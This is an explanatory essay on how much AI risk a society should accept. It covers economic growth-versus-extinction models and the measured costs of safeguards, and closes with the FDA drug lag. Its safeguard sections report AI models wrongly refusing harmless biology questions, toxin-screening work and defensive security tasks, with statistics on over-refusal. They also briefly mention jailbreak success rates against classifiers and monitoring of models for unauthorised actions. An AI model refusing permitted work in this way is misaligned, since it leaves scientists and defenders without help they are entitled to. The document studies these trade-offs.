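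A regulator can ban an act that certainly violates a right, but when there is only a small chance of a terrible outcome, it has to accept some probability above zero. Snyder Caron and Gupta point out that a policy of zero risk would almost certainly stifle a technology completely. Even a person who would never trade a life for money accepts a small risk of death when they cross the road to go shopping.

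A fixed cap may still be right for the worst outcomes. A and B risked a trillion-dollar loss, which a rich country could survive, and the sensible limit rose with the benefit. Human extinction would end the benefits and everything else people value, and no one could be compensated. A society might reasonably set one very low limit on that risk and refuse to raise it for any product, while letting benefits influence the limits on lesser harms. It would still have to decide how low to set the limit. Growth models offer one way to estimate how much extra prosperity would justify a small chance of extinction.

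## Economic models that trade growth against catastrophe

Economists who study this trade-off usually imagine a planner who chooses on everyone's behalf and wants the best outcome on average. The planner can leave AI undeveloped, so that life goes on much as before, or develop it, after which people either become far richer or die out. They then calculate the highest chance of extinction at which developing AI is still the better choice.

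That chance depends heavily on how much people gain from extra money when they are already fairly comfortable. Economists describe this with a utility function, *u*(*c*), which assigns a value to a year of life in which a person consumes an amount *c* of goods and services.

### A simplified calculation

This calculation is an illustration, not a published result. Death has a value of 0, and today's average consumption is 1. A year of life at that level has a value of *v* = 6, or six years' consumption. The Stanford economist Charles Jones derived the 6 from American figures in *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023). A typical value for the life of a 40-year-old is $10 million, or $250,000 for each of about 40 remaining years, which is roughly six times the average annual consumption of around $40,000.

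Suppose AI multiplies everyone's consumption by ten if it goes well, and kills everyone with probability *d*. The planner should accept if

(1 − *d*) × *u*(10) ≥ *u*(1) = 6.

If every doubling of consumption adds the same amount to the value of life, utility is logarithmic, and *u*(*c*) = 6 + ln *c*. A tenfold rise then lifts the value of a year from 6 to 8.3, and the planner accepts any risk up to

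*d* = ln 10 / (6 + ln 10) ≈ 28%.

Many economists assume that the gains shrink faster than this as people get richer. The coefficient of relative risk aversion, γ, measures how fast. Logarithmic utility has γ = 1. At γ = 2 each doubling adds half as much as the one before, and at γ = 3 a quarter as much. For γ above 1,

*u*(*c*) = *v* + (1 − *c*¹⁻ᵞ) / (γ − 1).

However large *c* becomes, this never exceeds *v* + 1/(γ − 1). If we put that ceiling into the planner's inequality, we get the most risk that any amount of consumption could justify:

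*d* = 1 / (1 + *v*(γ − 1)).

| Risk aversion γ | Value of a year at ten times today's consumption | Acceptable risk for tenfold consumption | Acceptable risk for unlimited consumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8.30 | 28% | anything short of certain extinction |
| 2 | 6.90 | 13% | 14% |
| 3 | 6.495 | 7.6% | 7.7% |

If a person's risk aversion (γ) is 2, a tenfold rise in consumption gives them nine-tenths of the utility they would gain from infinite wealth. They therefore have little reason to care whether AI would make people ten or a thousand times richer.

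### Faster growth and longer lives

In the simpler of Jones's two models, each year of running an advanced AI raises consumption by 10% but carries a small chance of extinction, and a planner decides how many years to run it. As people get richer, their lives become more valuable relative to further growth. The planner therefore stops running the AI when the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption, reaches the growth rate divided by the yearly risk.

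With a yearly risk of 1%, that ratio is 10. Under logarithmic utility the planner runs the AI for 40 years, which makes people 55 times richer if they survive and carries a one-in-three chance of killing everyone. At γ = 2 the planner stops after four and a half years, which raises consumption by 57% and carries a 4% chance of killing everyone.

With a yearly risk of 2%, the ratio is 5. A year of life is already worth 6, so the planner never starts using AI, even under logarithmic utility. Jones says he made up both risk figures, and nobody can yet measure AI risk well enough to tell 1% from 2%. An error of that size could therefore change the recommendation from 40 years of AI to none.

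The second model treats the risk as a single gamble at the start. Without AI, consumption grows by 2% a year and 1% of people die each year. With AI, consumption either grows by 10% a year or becomes infinite at once, and the death rate may fall by half, which would raise life expectancy from 100 to 200 years. Jones finds these limits on the acceptable risk of extinction:

| Risk aversion γ | 10% growth | 10% growth and half the death rate | Infinite consumption | Infinite consumption and half the death rate |
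|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 27% |

At γ = 2, the highest acceptable risk of catastrophe in exchange for infinite consumption is 7.1%. This is about half the 14% in the illustration, because people would have kept getting richer even without AI.

Longer lives raise the limit on acceptable risk far more than faster growth does. In these models, extra consumption is worth less the more people already have, while extra years of life keep about the same value, apart from discounting. If AI halved the death rate and left growth at 2%, Jones's formula would still give a limit of about 26%, nearly all of the 29%.

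This supports the critics' emphasis on medicine. On these assumptions, a risk limit that delays cures does much more harm than one that delays cheaper goods. But the model includes only one AI, which brings both the cures and the danger. If a narrower medical system could deliver many of the same cures with little risk of extinction, the planner should compare the dangerous AI with that system, and the extra risk worth taking would be much smaller.

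### How much a year of life is worth

*The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2026) uses a similar method and reaches a far stricter limit. In its baseline, γ is 1.5, the planner discounts the future by 3% a year, and an AI that takes over the main economic decisions raises growth from 1.75% a year to 30%. The planner accepts an immediate extinction risk of at most 0.28%. (One passage gives 0.0028%, but the table and later discussion give 0.28%.) Under logarithmic utility the limit is 45%, and at γ = 2 it is about 1 in 87,000.

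Jones's limit also falls as γ rises, but only from 35% to 4.9% over roughly the same range. Most of the difference comes from how the two papers value being alive. Jones adjusts his utility function so that a year of life is worth six years' consumption whatever γ is. Growiec and Prettner set utility to zero at a bare subsistence level and measure consumption as a multiple of that level. Their results imply that people today consume about 47,000 times what they need to survive, as if someone who spends $47,000 a year could survive on $1 a year.

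A year of life is then worth about 430 years of consumption at γ = 1.5, and about 47,000 years of consumption at γ = 2. If subsistence cost $1,000 a year instead, the baseline limit would rise from 0.28% to about 9%. With Jones's value of 6, the limit would be about 16%.

The 0.28% is therefore weak evidence that people with ordinary attitudes to risk would want a very strict limit. One could still argue for placing a very high value on survival, for instance because extinction would also end every project and tradition people care about. But that would be a moral argument, and the amounts people pay to avoid accidents don't support it.

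### Patience and people not yet born

A planner who discounts the future gives less weight to gains and losses the later they come. At 3% a year, a year of life 196 years from now counts for 0.28% as much as a year today. Growiec and Prettner find that their baseline planner would develop an AI certain to cause human extinction, provided extinction came at least 196 years after the AI took over. Many people would reject that choice, because those alive in 196 years would lose as much as anyone alive today.

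Greater patience can make a planner either more or less cautious. In Jones's model with infinite consumption and γ = 2, a lower discount rate cuts the acceptable risk from 7.1% to 3.1% if AI has no effect on lifespans, but raises it from 30% to 91% if AI halves the death rate.

To get the 91%, Jones adds the death rate to the planner's discount rate and subtracts the birth rate. In this example the total is 0.55% a year without AI and 0.05% with it, so the future with AI is worth about eleven times as much. A small change in either total would change the 91% a lot. Jones also gives a simpler example, in which a fixed number of people are born each year and the planner doesn't discount the future. Doubling their lifespans then doubles the number of people alive at any time, which justifies an extinction risk of at most 50%.

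Bostrom, whose 2026 paper counts only people alive now, reaches a very high limit from longer lives alone. He assumes that people have 40 years left on average without superintelligence. With it, they might face the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old for as long as they live, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. Developing superintelligence then lengthens the average life if the risk of immediate death for everyone is below

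1 − 40/1,400 ≈ 97%.

This treats a 3% chance of living another 1,400 years as equal to being sure of another 40, a trade few people would make. Bostrom starts there, then moves to models that discount later years or value each additional year less. With a constant death rate and a discount rate of 3% a year, the 97% limit falls to about 44%. If superintelligence added only 20 years to the average life, the limit without discounting would be 33%.

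Counting future people usually makes extinction look much worse, but governments may be unable to use that argument. Shulman and Thornley, in *Longtermism's Limited Role*, point out that it also implies governments should reduce the risk of catastrophe even when doing so demands extreme sacrifices from people alive today, which a democracy can't adopt as policy. They argue that standard cost-benefit analysis already justifies spending much more on preventing catastrophes, so governments don't need to appeal to future generations.

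Leaving out future people loosens the limit on acceptable risk, though. According to *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, a risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity, while selfish people who value their own survival should accept an even higher one. Voters who think mainly of their own lives would probably choose a looser limit than voters who think of their grandchildren.

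### Whether waiting makes AI safer

The calculations so far compare having AI now with never having it, but a risk limit more often delays AI. Delay makes sense if researchers can use the time to make the system safer, which is part of the reasoning behind the 2026 calls to slow AI development.

Bostrom models this choice by letting the chance of catastrophe, *P*, fall as safety research advances. Let *m*₀ be the yearly death rate before superintelligence and *m*₁ the rate after a successful launch. Without discounting, it is worth waiting as long as the yearly fall in *P* is greater than

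*m*₀(1 − *P*) − *m*₁.

Life expectancies of 40 and 1,400 years correspond to yearly death rates of 2.5% and 0.07%. If *P* is 20%, waiting is worthwhile only while safety research lowers *P* by more than about 1.9 percentage points a year.

Faster safety research doesn't always justify a longer wait. Starting from a 20% risk, the formula gives these results for three invented rates of progress:

- If research removes 10% of the remaining risk each year, the best delay is about eight months, because each further year brings too little safety.
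- If it removes 40% each year, the best delay is about three years, and the risk at launch is about 4.5%.
- If it removes 90% each year, the best delay is about 15 months, because the system is soon safe enough.

Bostrom finds the same pattern, and the best delay is usually less than ten years. The main exception is when the risk is very high and hardly falls, which can justify a much longer delay or no launch at all.

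The constant death rate probably makes these delays too short. Bostrom cites 170,000 deaths a day, or under 0.8% of the world's population a year, while the model's rate is 2.5%. Most people alive today are far from death, so they lose less by waiting a few years than the formula implies. At the actual death rate, waiting would be worthwhile as long as research lowered a 20% risk by roughly half a percentage point a year.

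For many settings, Bostrom recommends moving quickly to a capable system and then pausing briefly before full deployment. This advice is more consistent with limiting deployment than with limiting development. Researchers could use the pause to test the actual system, and they would probably learn more that way than by guessing about one that nobody has built. He also warns that a badly implemented pause could do more harm than good.

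Houlden (2024) extends Jones's model in *The AI Dilemma* to include pauses for safety work and the growth that would happen without AI. Both additions weaken the case for accepting a high risk, because they make the alternative to launching now more attractive. In August 2025 Houlden reported an error in the code that calculates the best length of pause. With the error corrected, a pause is optimal in some cases.

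### Whether the harm can be undone

Waiting can be useful even if nobody does any safety research, because people may learn whether the technology is dangerous. Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, study a planner who decides when each sector of the economy should switch to a new technology. The new technology's productivity grows faster than the old one's, but the new technology may turn out to have very harmful uses. If it does, some of the sectors that adopted it cannot switch back. Acemoglu and Lensman give the example of ChatGPT in secondary schools, which might be impossible to remove even after it proved harmful to learning.

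Let *μ* be the planner's current belief that the technology is dangerous, *λ* the yearly rate at which the danger would come to light if it existed, *η* the chance that a sector gets stuck, and *L* the total loss if it does. A sector should adopt when its yearly gain from the new technology is greater than

*μ* × *λ* × *η* × *L*.

As years pass without a disaster, *μ* falls. Suppose the planner starts with a 50% belief that the technology is dangerous, and that *λ* is 10% a year. The belief falls to 27% after ten years without a disaster, 12% after 20, and 5% after 30. If *η* is 50% and *L* is $200 billion, the sector should adopt at the outset only if it gains more than $5 billion a year. After 20 years without a disaster, with the same *L*, a gain of $1.2 billion a year is enough.

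Some sectors should therefore adopt early and others should wait. In most cases adoption starts slowly and speeds up as the planner grows more confident. If every sector could switch back immediately, *η* would be zero and the planner would use the technology wherever it was worthwhile. Acemoglu and Lensman's planner is risk-neutral, meaning they care only about the average outcome, but still waits because some mistakes are permanent.

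They also find that a faster-growing technology can call for slower adoption. This holds only if a disaster would do large damage that grows with the technology's power, as it might if a more capable AI could write more convincing disinformation. Fast growth also makes the distant future so valuable that getting stuck with a harmful technology would matter far more than losing a few early years. A critic who says that AI is too promising to delay would have to show that one of these assumptions is wrong.

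Some of the model's assumptions are questionable. In the model, the technology improves at the same speed whether or not anyone uses it, so the results apply to a limit on deployment, not to a pause in development. The household also lives forever, so the model omits the deaths of people waiting for a cure, the loss that drives Bostrom's calculation.

Acemoglu and Lensman also assume that learning about a technology does not depend on using it, arguing that people can recognise many misuses before it is widespread. That seems reasonable for a cyberattack that researchers can try in a laboratory, but less so for effects on schools or jobs, which may appear only after many people have used the system for years. If people learn mainly from use, they learn little by waiting. Project Syndicate's *The Right Way to Regulate AI* proposes small-scale experiments instead of a pause, to find harms early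 enough to limit the damage. People would learn more from a trial in 50 schools than from a ban, and the trial would be much easier to reverse than a national rollout.

In the model in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, private firms that bear only part of the damage adopt a new technology too fast, and sectors may adopt it in the wrong order. Disinformation on social media, for example, could be disastrous for democracy but profitable for the platforms, so the sector that should adopt last might adopt first. A separate tax for each sector could correct this by charging firms for the harm they risk. A single rule for all sectors helps but is generally not enough. If separate taxes are impractical, a regulator can improve matters by banning the technology in the most dangerous sectors until the risk is low enough, while other sectors keep its benefits.

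### How much to spend on safety

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) assumes that companies will develop AI anyway and estimates how much society should pay to make it safer. He starts from Covid-19, which had a death rate of about 0.3%. The United States lost nearly 4% of GDP as people tried to avoid the disease. If a life is valued at $10 million, avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000 to each person, which is more than the country's annual GDP per person of $85,000.

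In Jones's baseline, AI carries a 1% risk of extinction over ten years, and safety spending can remove at most half of that risk. Spending one year's GDP would remove half of the removable part. The planner cares only about people alive now. Jones concludes that society should spend 15.8% of GDP every year for the decade, which would lower the risk from 1% to 0.67%. He also ran the model 10 million times with inputs drawn from wide ranges. Optimal spending averaged 8.1% of GDP a year, although it was zero in a third of the runs.

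These results are hard to reconcile with the paper's own value of life. Spending 15.8% of GDP for ten years costs 1.58 years' GDP. By the end of the decade, Jones values the average remaining life at about 120 years' consumption, and consumption equals GDP in the model. Cutting risk by 0.33 percentage points is then worth about 0.4 years' GDP, roughly a quarter of what it costs. The likely cause is that this March 2025 draft measures income and spending by the decade but the value of life in years of income. If the units matched, the baseline planner would spend nothing. Spending would be worthwhile only if it could remove a risk of more than about 1.2%, and the baseline assumes 0.5%.

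The basic argument works without the model. Spending 1% of GDP for ten years costs the average American about $8,500. At $10 million per life, this is worthwhile if it lowers the chance of extinction by more than 0.085 percentage points. Nobody knows whether it would, and Jones told Gilson (2026) that he couldn't say exactly what the right number is.

One percent of American GDP is nearly $300 billion a year. Growiec and Prettner cite an estimate that the world spent about $50 million on reducing catastrophic risk from AI in 2020. Spending has surely grown since then, but even a thousandfold increase would leave it far below 1% of American GDP. The first projects are likely to be the most useful, so increasing current spending is much easier to justify than raising it to 15.8%.

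Growiec and Prettner also calculate the most consumption people would give up to remove a risk completely. Under logarithmic utility and with growth of 30% a year, they would give up 87.5% of their consumption every year, forever, to avoid a 10% chance of immediate extinction. At that growth rate, the remaining eighth would match today's total consumption after about seven years. The estimate assumes that the risk is removed completely, which nobody currently offers.

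### Probabilities and votes

All of these models take the probability of catastrophe as given. Jones cites a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers whose median estimate of existential risk was 5% or 10%, depending on the question. Growiec and Prettner list individual estimates from below 0.01% to above 95%. At γ = 2, Jones's planner accepts a risk of up to 4.9% for 10% growth alone, and up to 29% if AI also halves the death rate. At the median estimate, the planner would therefore reject the AI in the first case and accept it in the second. At the lowest individual estimate the planner would accept it in both cases, and at the highest would reject it in both. Economic models can't narrow the range of estimates, because that requires evidence about AI systems and the people who would misuse them.

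Jones notes that poor people should be more willing than rich people to gamble on AI, because they gain more from extra consumption. In the simplified calculation with γ = 2, someone with half the average consumption would accept a risk of up to 29% in return for unlimited wealth, while someone with twice the average would accept at most 7%. The middle voter in most countries consumes less than the average, so a vote could set a looser limit than a planner who works with averages would.

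The public might choose a looser or a stricter limit than the planner in these models, and finding out which would require asking them. The models treat a 10% chance that everyone dies as no worse than the certain death of 10% of the population. Jones says that many people feel otherwise, and that taking this into account could lower the acceptable risk. Growiec and Prettner add that people may be more willing to risk their own deaths than the extinction of humanity. They also expect that a few political leaders and heads of AI companies will make the decision, and suspect that these people are unusually willing to take such risks.

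## What safeguards cost legitimate users

Growth models add up AI's benefits for a whole society, but individual users lose benefits in smaller amounts when a safeguard blocks a harmless question, slows an answer, or limits a useful function to people the developer has vetted. Since early 2025, AI companies have published measurements of some of these losses, mostly for safeguards against biological, chemical and cyber attacks.

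### Refusals and computing costs

Some of the most detailed figures are for Anthropic's classifiers, AI models that check users' requests and Claude's answers for help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and block whatever they classify as dangerous. Anthropic trains them on examples generated from written rules, which allow recipes for mustard, for instance, but not mustard gas.

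Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that an early prototype of the classifiers refused too many harmless requests and used a lot of computing power. The company then compared Claude with and without an improved version. In a random sample of 5,000 Free and Pro conversations on Claude.ai, the classifiers raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations. This increase was not statistically significant, so the true figure could be close to zero or much higher. The classifiers also added 23.7% to computing costs. They reduced the success rate of 10,000 machine-written attempts to get around Claude's safeguards from 86% to 4.4%.

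The next version needs much less computing power. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, describe a system in which a simple check of the model's internal activity screens all traffic and sends only suspicious exchanges, about 5.5% of the total, to a larger classifier. They tested it on Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic from 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026, running it in the background without affecting users, and it flagged 0.05% of requests. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that this rate is 87% lower than the original system's and that the new system adds roughly 1% to the computing power required.

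The 87% probably exaggerates the improvement. Cunningham and colleagues also give a refusal rate of 0.073%, rather than 0.38%, for a system of the older design, and compared with that, refusals fell by about a third. The two headline figures also measure different things, because the 2025 sample consisted of conversations and the later one of requests. At 0.05% per request, someone who sends 20 requests in a conversation has nearly a 1% chance of at least one block, if blocks are independent. However, the 0.05% includes every request the system would have refused, some of which were presumably harmful.

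The new system needs only 3.5% as much computing power as the older design. Cunningham and colleagues also tested a version with a slightly lower refusal rate, 0.036%, but it needed eight times as much computing power as the one they chose. A developer can therefore sometimes reduce refusals by using more computing power for the filter.

A safeguard that costs little to run can still refuse many harmless requests. *0%, 45%, or 99%* (2026) compares two published safeguards, *ECSO* and *SAGE*. ECSO calls the model up to four times per request and processes about 1.4 times as much text as an unprotected model in the median case. When the researchers attached an image to each request, SAGE cost less to run than ECSO on a Gemini model but refused between 76% and 100% of the harmless requests. A company that looked only at its computing bill would choose SAGE, and most of the burden would fall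 on its users.

Extra checks also take time and computing power. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI began releasing in September 2026, has classifiers that pause an answer while a separate check determines whether it is harmful, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). The company also monitors Astra for unauthorised actions whenever the model uses tools, such as a web browser or a code editor. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) says this monitoring comes "with significant compute cost" but gives no figure.

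### When a block is worthwhile

A filter that rarely blocks legitimate requests can still block far more of them than harmful ones, because harmful requests are rare. Suppose that 10 of every 1,000,000 requests are harmful, and that a filter catches 95% of these and wrongly blocks 0.4% of the rest. The two rates are close to Anthropic's 2025 figures, but the number of harmful requests is invented. The filter would block about 4,000 legitimate requests to stop 9.5 harmful ones, or about 421 for each. The filter is worthwhile only if answering one harmful request does more than 421 times as much harm as blocking one legitimate request.

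The worst harms easily meet this test. If a blocked answer costs the user $5 of lost time, the filter is worthwhile when a harmful answer would cause at least $2,105 of expected damage. A one-in-a-million chance of contributing to a $10 billion biological attack is $10,000 of expected damage. But the same filter would not be worthwhile if it only prevented Claude from writing offensive jokes.

The earlier rule for releasing a whole system also works for a single request. Let *p* be the probability that the request is harmful, *B* the benefit of a legitimate answer, and *H* the harm of a harmful one. Answering is worth (1 − *p*)*B* − *pH* on average, and blocking is worth nothing. It is therefore better to block when

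*p* > *B* / (*B* + *H*).

If *H* is 421 times *B*, the cutoff is 1 in 422, or 0.24%. The filter only just breaks even because the same share of its blocks is correct.

A filter can pass this test on average and still block too much. Suppose *H* is 1,000 times *B*, and that the blocked requests fall into two groups:

- The strongly suspicious group contains 9 harmful requests and 1,000 legitimate ones, so 0.89% are harmful.
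- The borderline group contains 0.5 harmful requests on average and 3,000 legitimate ones, so 0.017% are harmful.

The whole filter prevents harm equivalent to losing 9,500 legitimate answers but blocks 4,000 legitimate answers, for a net gain of 5,500. If it blocked only the strongly suspicious group, it would prevent harm equivalent to 9,000 and block 1,000, for a net gain of 8,000. The filter is beneficial overall, but its borderline blocks do more harm than good, because they prevent harm equivalent to only 500 legitimate answers and block 3,000.

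A society's risk preference moves the cutoff by changing how heavily a harmful answer counts. A more cautious society might count each unit of harm as ten, and a more tolerant one as a tenth.

| Weight on harm | Harmful answer, in legitimate answers | Cutoff | What the filter should block | Harmful requests stopped | Legitimate requests blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-tenth | 100 | 0.99% | nothing | 0 | 0 |
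| One | 1,000 | 0.10% | strongly suspicious group | 9 | 1,000 |
| Ten | 10,000 | 0.01% | both groups | 9.5 | 4,000 |

This supports the defenders' claim that a safeguard's burden on legitimate users depends partly on how much risk a society chooses to accept. It also shows how quickly that burden grows with extra caution. The most cautious society in the table blocks 3,000 more legitimate requests than the middle one to stop 0.5 more harmful requests.

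Moving the cutoff always trades one kind of mistake for the other, but a better filter can reduce both. Suppose a new filter catches 99% of harmful requests and wrongly blocks 0.05% of legitimate ones. It misses 0.1 harmful requests and blocks 500 legitimate ones, for a total loss of 600 when *H* is 1,000 times *B*. The old filter's loss is 2,000 even at its best setting. Anthropic's classifiers improved in this way between versions. Refusals fell by about a third, and testers found serious weaknesses about a quarter as often per attempt.

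In practice nobody knows *B*, because refusal statistics count every refusal equally, whatever the lost work was worth. A pupil whose biology question Claude refuses can look it up in a textbook and lose a minute. If Claude refuses to help a security engineer confirm that a flaw is dangerous, the engineer may leave it unrepaired, and thieves may find it first.

### Biologists and chemists

A safeguard's average effect across all users is a poor measure of its effect on specialists. Most people never ask about toxins or viruses, so a filter for weapons research hardly affects them, but someone who works on these subjects may ask such questions all day.

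An appendix to Anthropic's technical paper *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that the company's first-generation classifiers wrongly blocked 1.5% of the chemistry questions in MMLU, a general exam for AI models, and 26% of those in GPQA, a harder, graduate-level test. If one request in 1,000 were a graduate-level chemistry question, blocking 26% of these would add only 0.026 percentage points to the overall refusal rate, but a chemist who asked ten a day would have two or three blocked. In the paper's tests, larger classifiers generally made fewer of these mistakes, so wrongful blocks may become less common as the technology improves.

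Biologists complained about Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic made widely available in the summer of 2026. In July, NDTV Profit's *Claude Fable 5 AI Model Refuses To Explain Caterpillar Metamorphosis Into Butterfly* reported that users had posted screenshots of the model refusing to explain how a caterpillar becomes a butterfly or to list open questions in cancer research. Anthropic told users in a notice that the safeguards were "intentionally broad right now". In Cremieux's *Anthropic, please don't ruin bio for everyone*, an anonymous biologist wrote that the restrictions blocked undergraduate coursework and questions about personal health, and feared that similar rules for every new model could slow the discovery of therapies.

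Screenshots can't establish how often this happened, because people post the absurd refusals and not the ordinary answers. But Anthropic evidently agreed that the model was refusing too many legitimate requests. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* that on 7 August the company cut Fable 5's biology blocks by about 85% to reduce false positives, while continuing to bar dual-use work in fields such as virology and toxicology. For about five weeks, then, most of the biology requests the model blocked were ones the company was soon willing to answer. The cut could have come from a more accurate filter, which need not add any risk, or from a looser cutoff, which usually does.

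Researchers outside the company have found large differences between Claude models. The test in *BioFirewall* (2026) asked them to screen biological sequences for danger, some from toxins and some harmless:

| Model | Refused to assess toxin sequences | Refused to assess harmless sequences |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 82.8% | 37.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 76.4% | 6.6% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0% | 0% |

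Opus refused nearly as many toxin sequences as Sonnet but less than a fifth as many harmless ones. Since the margins of error for the toxin figures overlap, Opus may be just as protective. Refusing harmless sequences also hinders screening, which is itself safety work.

In OpenAI's own testing, Astra responded safely to more of the most severe requests than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, but wrongly refused more benign biology requests. Its rate of safe responses was 99.8%, up from 94.3% for Sol. It wrongly refused 2.2% of the benign biology requests, compared with 1.1% for Sol and 8.3% for the older GPT-5.5. OpenAI calls the increase in wrong refusals a slight regression, and says that across all subjects Astra is less likely to refuse harmless requests.

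SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, found a bigger change when it tested the two models with their safeguards on. Astra refused 82.9% of the requests it should have refused, up from 66.2%, but it also failed to answer 4.7% of benign requests, up from 1%. If one biology request in 10,000 were harmful, Astra would refuse about 2,200 more benign requests for each additional harmful one it refused. By the blocking rule, the change would be worthwhile only if answering a harmful request did more than about 2,200 times as much harm as refusing a benign one. The test questions are probably harder to classify than ordinary ones, so the real ratio may be lower.

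Refusals also make a model less useful in the laboratory. OpenAI tested Astra on 156 questions about mistakes in laboratory procedures, written by scientists with doctorates. Astra scored 48.4%, or 63.5% after an adjustment for refusals. If OpenAI adjusted the score by leaving out refused questions, as SecureBio does in its tests, Astra refused almost a quarter of the questions. Even the lower score beat the 80th percentile of human experts who took the test, which was 36.4%, so a scientist whose question is refused may have no colleague who can answer it as well.

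Sometimes it is impossible to tell whether a refusal was a mistake. In 2026, Anthropic cut off several users whose work looked close to bioweapons research, according to Tom's Guide's *Anthropic says it blocked researchers using Claude for possible bioweapon research*. One had asked for help with a grant proposal to modify a virus, which can have legitimate scientific purposes. The company said it couldn't determine whether the researchers' intentions were benign. To measure a false-refusal rate, somebody has to label such requests as legitimate or harmful, and in published tests that is often the developer of the safeguard being tested.

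The figures also leave out people who give up. Some Fable 5 users threatened to cancel their subscriptions, and others probably stopped asking about biology. Suppose 100 of 1,000 users are biologists, everyone sends the same number of requests, and the filter blocks 10% of the biologists' requests and nobody else's. The overall refusal rate is 1%. If half the biologists leave, the rate falls to 0.53%, even though the filter is the same and the harm to science is greater. Anthropic's 2025 sample had a similar gap because it covered conversations on the Free and Pro plans and missed companies that use Claude through their own software.

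### Security researchers and trusted access

Security researchers find it even harder than biologists to prove that a request is harmless, because defending a computer system often requires attacking it first. To find out whether a flaw is serious, an engineer may write a proof of concept, a small program that exploits the flaw, but a criminal needs the same program. OpenAI acknowledges that its cyber safeguards can block legitimate defensive work, and Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that many defenders had faced high refusal rates across the leading models.

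OpenAI's response is trusted access, in which the company checks who users are and relaxes the safeguards for those it approves. Its cyber scheme, Daybreak, had two levels in August 2026. Daybreak Blue gave users GPT-5.6 Sol without the outer filters that screen cyber requests. Daybreak Red gave its users GPT-5.6-Cyber, a version trained to refuse less.

The blocking rule explains why this can work. Suppose one in 200 requests for a working exploit from anonymous accounts is malicious, compared with one in 50,000 from vetted security teams. If answering a malicious request does 1,000 times as much harm as refusing a legitimate one, the cutoff is about one malicious request in 1,000. The developer should then refuse the anonymous users and help the vetted ones, even when they type the same words. Vetting restores benefits without requiring anyone to accept more risk per request.

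OpenAI's measurements suggest that vetted users regain much of the capability that safeguards block. Astra completed 2.4% of tasks requiring a proof of concept with standard access and 92% with Daybreak Blue. For red-teaming, which means attacking a system with its owner's permission to find weaknesses, completion rose from 7.4% to 76.9%. Both models completed every task in finding, analysing and patching flaws under Daybreak Blue.

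More advanced work stays restricted. OpenAI separately tests requests such as chaining several exploits together or bypassing a login. According to The Next Web, the standard version of GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% of these, Sol under Daybreak Blue 2%, and GPT-5.6-Cyber 95%. Removing the outer filters made almost no difference because OpenAI had trained the refusals into the model itself, and it had to train another version to remove them. The previous specialist model, GPT-5.5-Cyber, completed 57.3%, so even approved users lacked much of this capability until August.

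A low completion rate on this test doesn't necessarily mean a high rate of false refusals, because OpenAI intends to withhold such help from the general public, and some of the people who ask for it are criminals. The figures show how much help the models withhold from an unvetted professional, but not how many professionals asked for it or what they would have done with it. OpenAI said ordinary trusted access to GPT-5.5, an earlier model, could handle the vast majority of legitimate defensive work.

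Astra is the first model OpenAI rates "Critical" for cyber capability, and the company restricted it further. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that only a small group of testers would get its most advanced cyber functions at first, followed by Daybreak Blue users. Even with Daybreak Blue, Astra fully completed only 3.5% of the requests in the advanced test.

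Users with no interest in hacking can lose time as well. OpenAI warned in *Path to Astra* (2026) that its checks might slow, pause or stop legitimate work, including long tasks and work that doesn't appear to involve security. People who use ChatGPT or OpenAI's coding tool, Codex, may be able to review a paused task and continue. If a business reaches the model through its own software, the task stops. OpenAI expected more disruption at launch than it ultimately intends. TechRadar reported that the staggered release frustrated users and that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised and promised broader access soon.

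Trusted access also burdens people who can't easily prove who they are or why they need the model. OpenAI requires individuals to verify their identity and turn on stronger account security before they use Daybreak Blue, and it restricts access in places it considers high-risk. In April 2026 it was expanding the cyber scheme to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams, according to VPNCentral's *OpenAI expands Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT-5.4-Cyber for vetted defenders*. A volunteer who maintains widely used free software may need a proof of concept as much as a bank does, but have much less time to apply for permission. OpenAI's biology scheme accepts only organisations, so a student or an independent scientist would need an institution to apply for them. The system card describes both schemes but omits how many applicants OpenAI rejects and how long the others wait.

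## Delay counted in lives: drug approval and self-driving cars

For new medicines and self-driving cars, researchers have estimated both the harm of releasing a product too early and the harm of waiting, sometimes in lives lost. Refusal rates don't measure how much a blocked answer or a late model harms people's health.

### The drug lag

Congress tightened American drug law in 1962, after the sedative thalidomide had caused birth defects in thousands of babies abroad. Companies already had to show the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that a new drug was safe. The amendments also made them prove that it worked, gave the FDA control over clinical trials, and removed the agency's deadline for rejecting a drug or letting it through. Critics soon complained of a "drug lag", in which Americans got new medicines later than patients elsewhere, or never.

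Peltzman (1973), in *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation*, tried to work out whether the amendments were worth it. Companies introduced an average of 41.5 wholly new drugs a year from 1951 to 1962, but only 16.1 a year from 1963 to 1970. To estimate what would have happened without the amendments, Peltzman used data from the earlier years to fit a model that predicted the number of new drugs from the number of prescriptions, spending on doctors, and the number of drugs already developed. The model predicted about 41 new drugs a year for the later period, and Peltzman attributed the whole difference to the amendments.

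Patients would have lost little if the missing drugs were useless. Peltzman argued that if exaggerated claims had been fooling doctors before 1962, sales of new drugs should have dropped as doctors learned better, but sales hardly dropped. Using a deliberately harsh reading of American Medical Association evaluations, he also counted 16 of 80 drugs from 1960–62 as ineffective or no better than something cheaper, compared with 9 of 94 from 1964–70. The fall could be due to chance, and Peltzman found that waste was about the same share of the drugs' total value in both periods.

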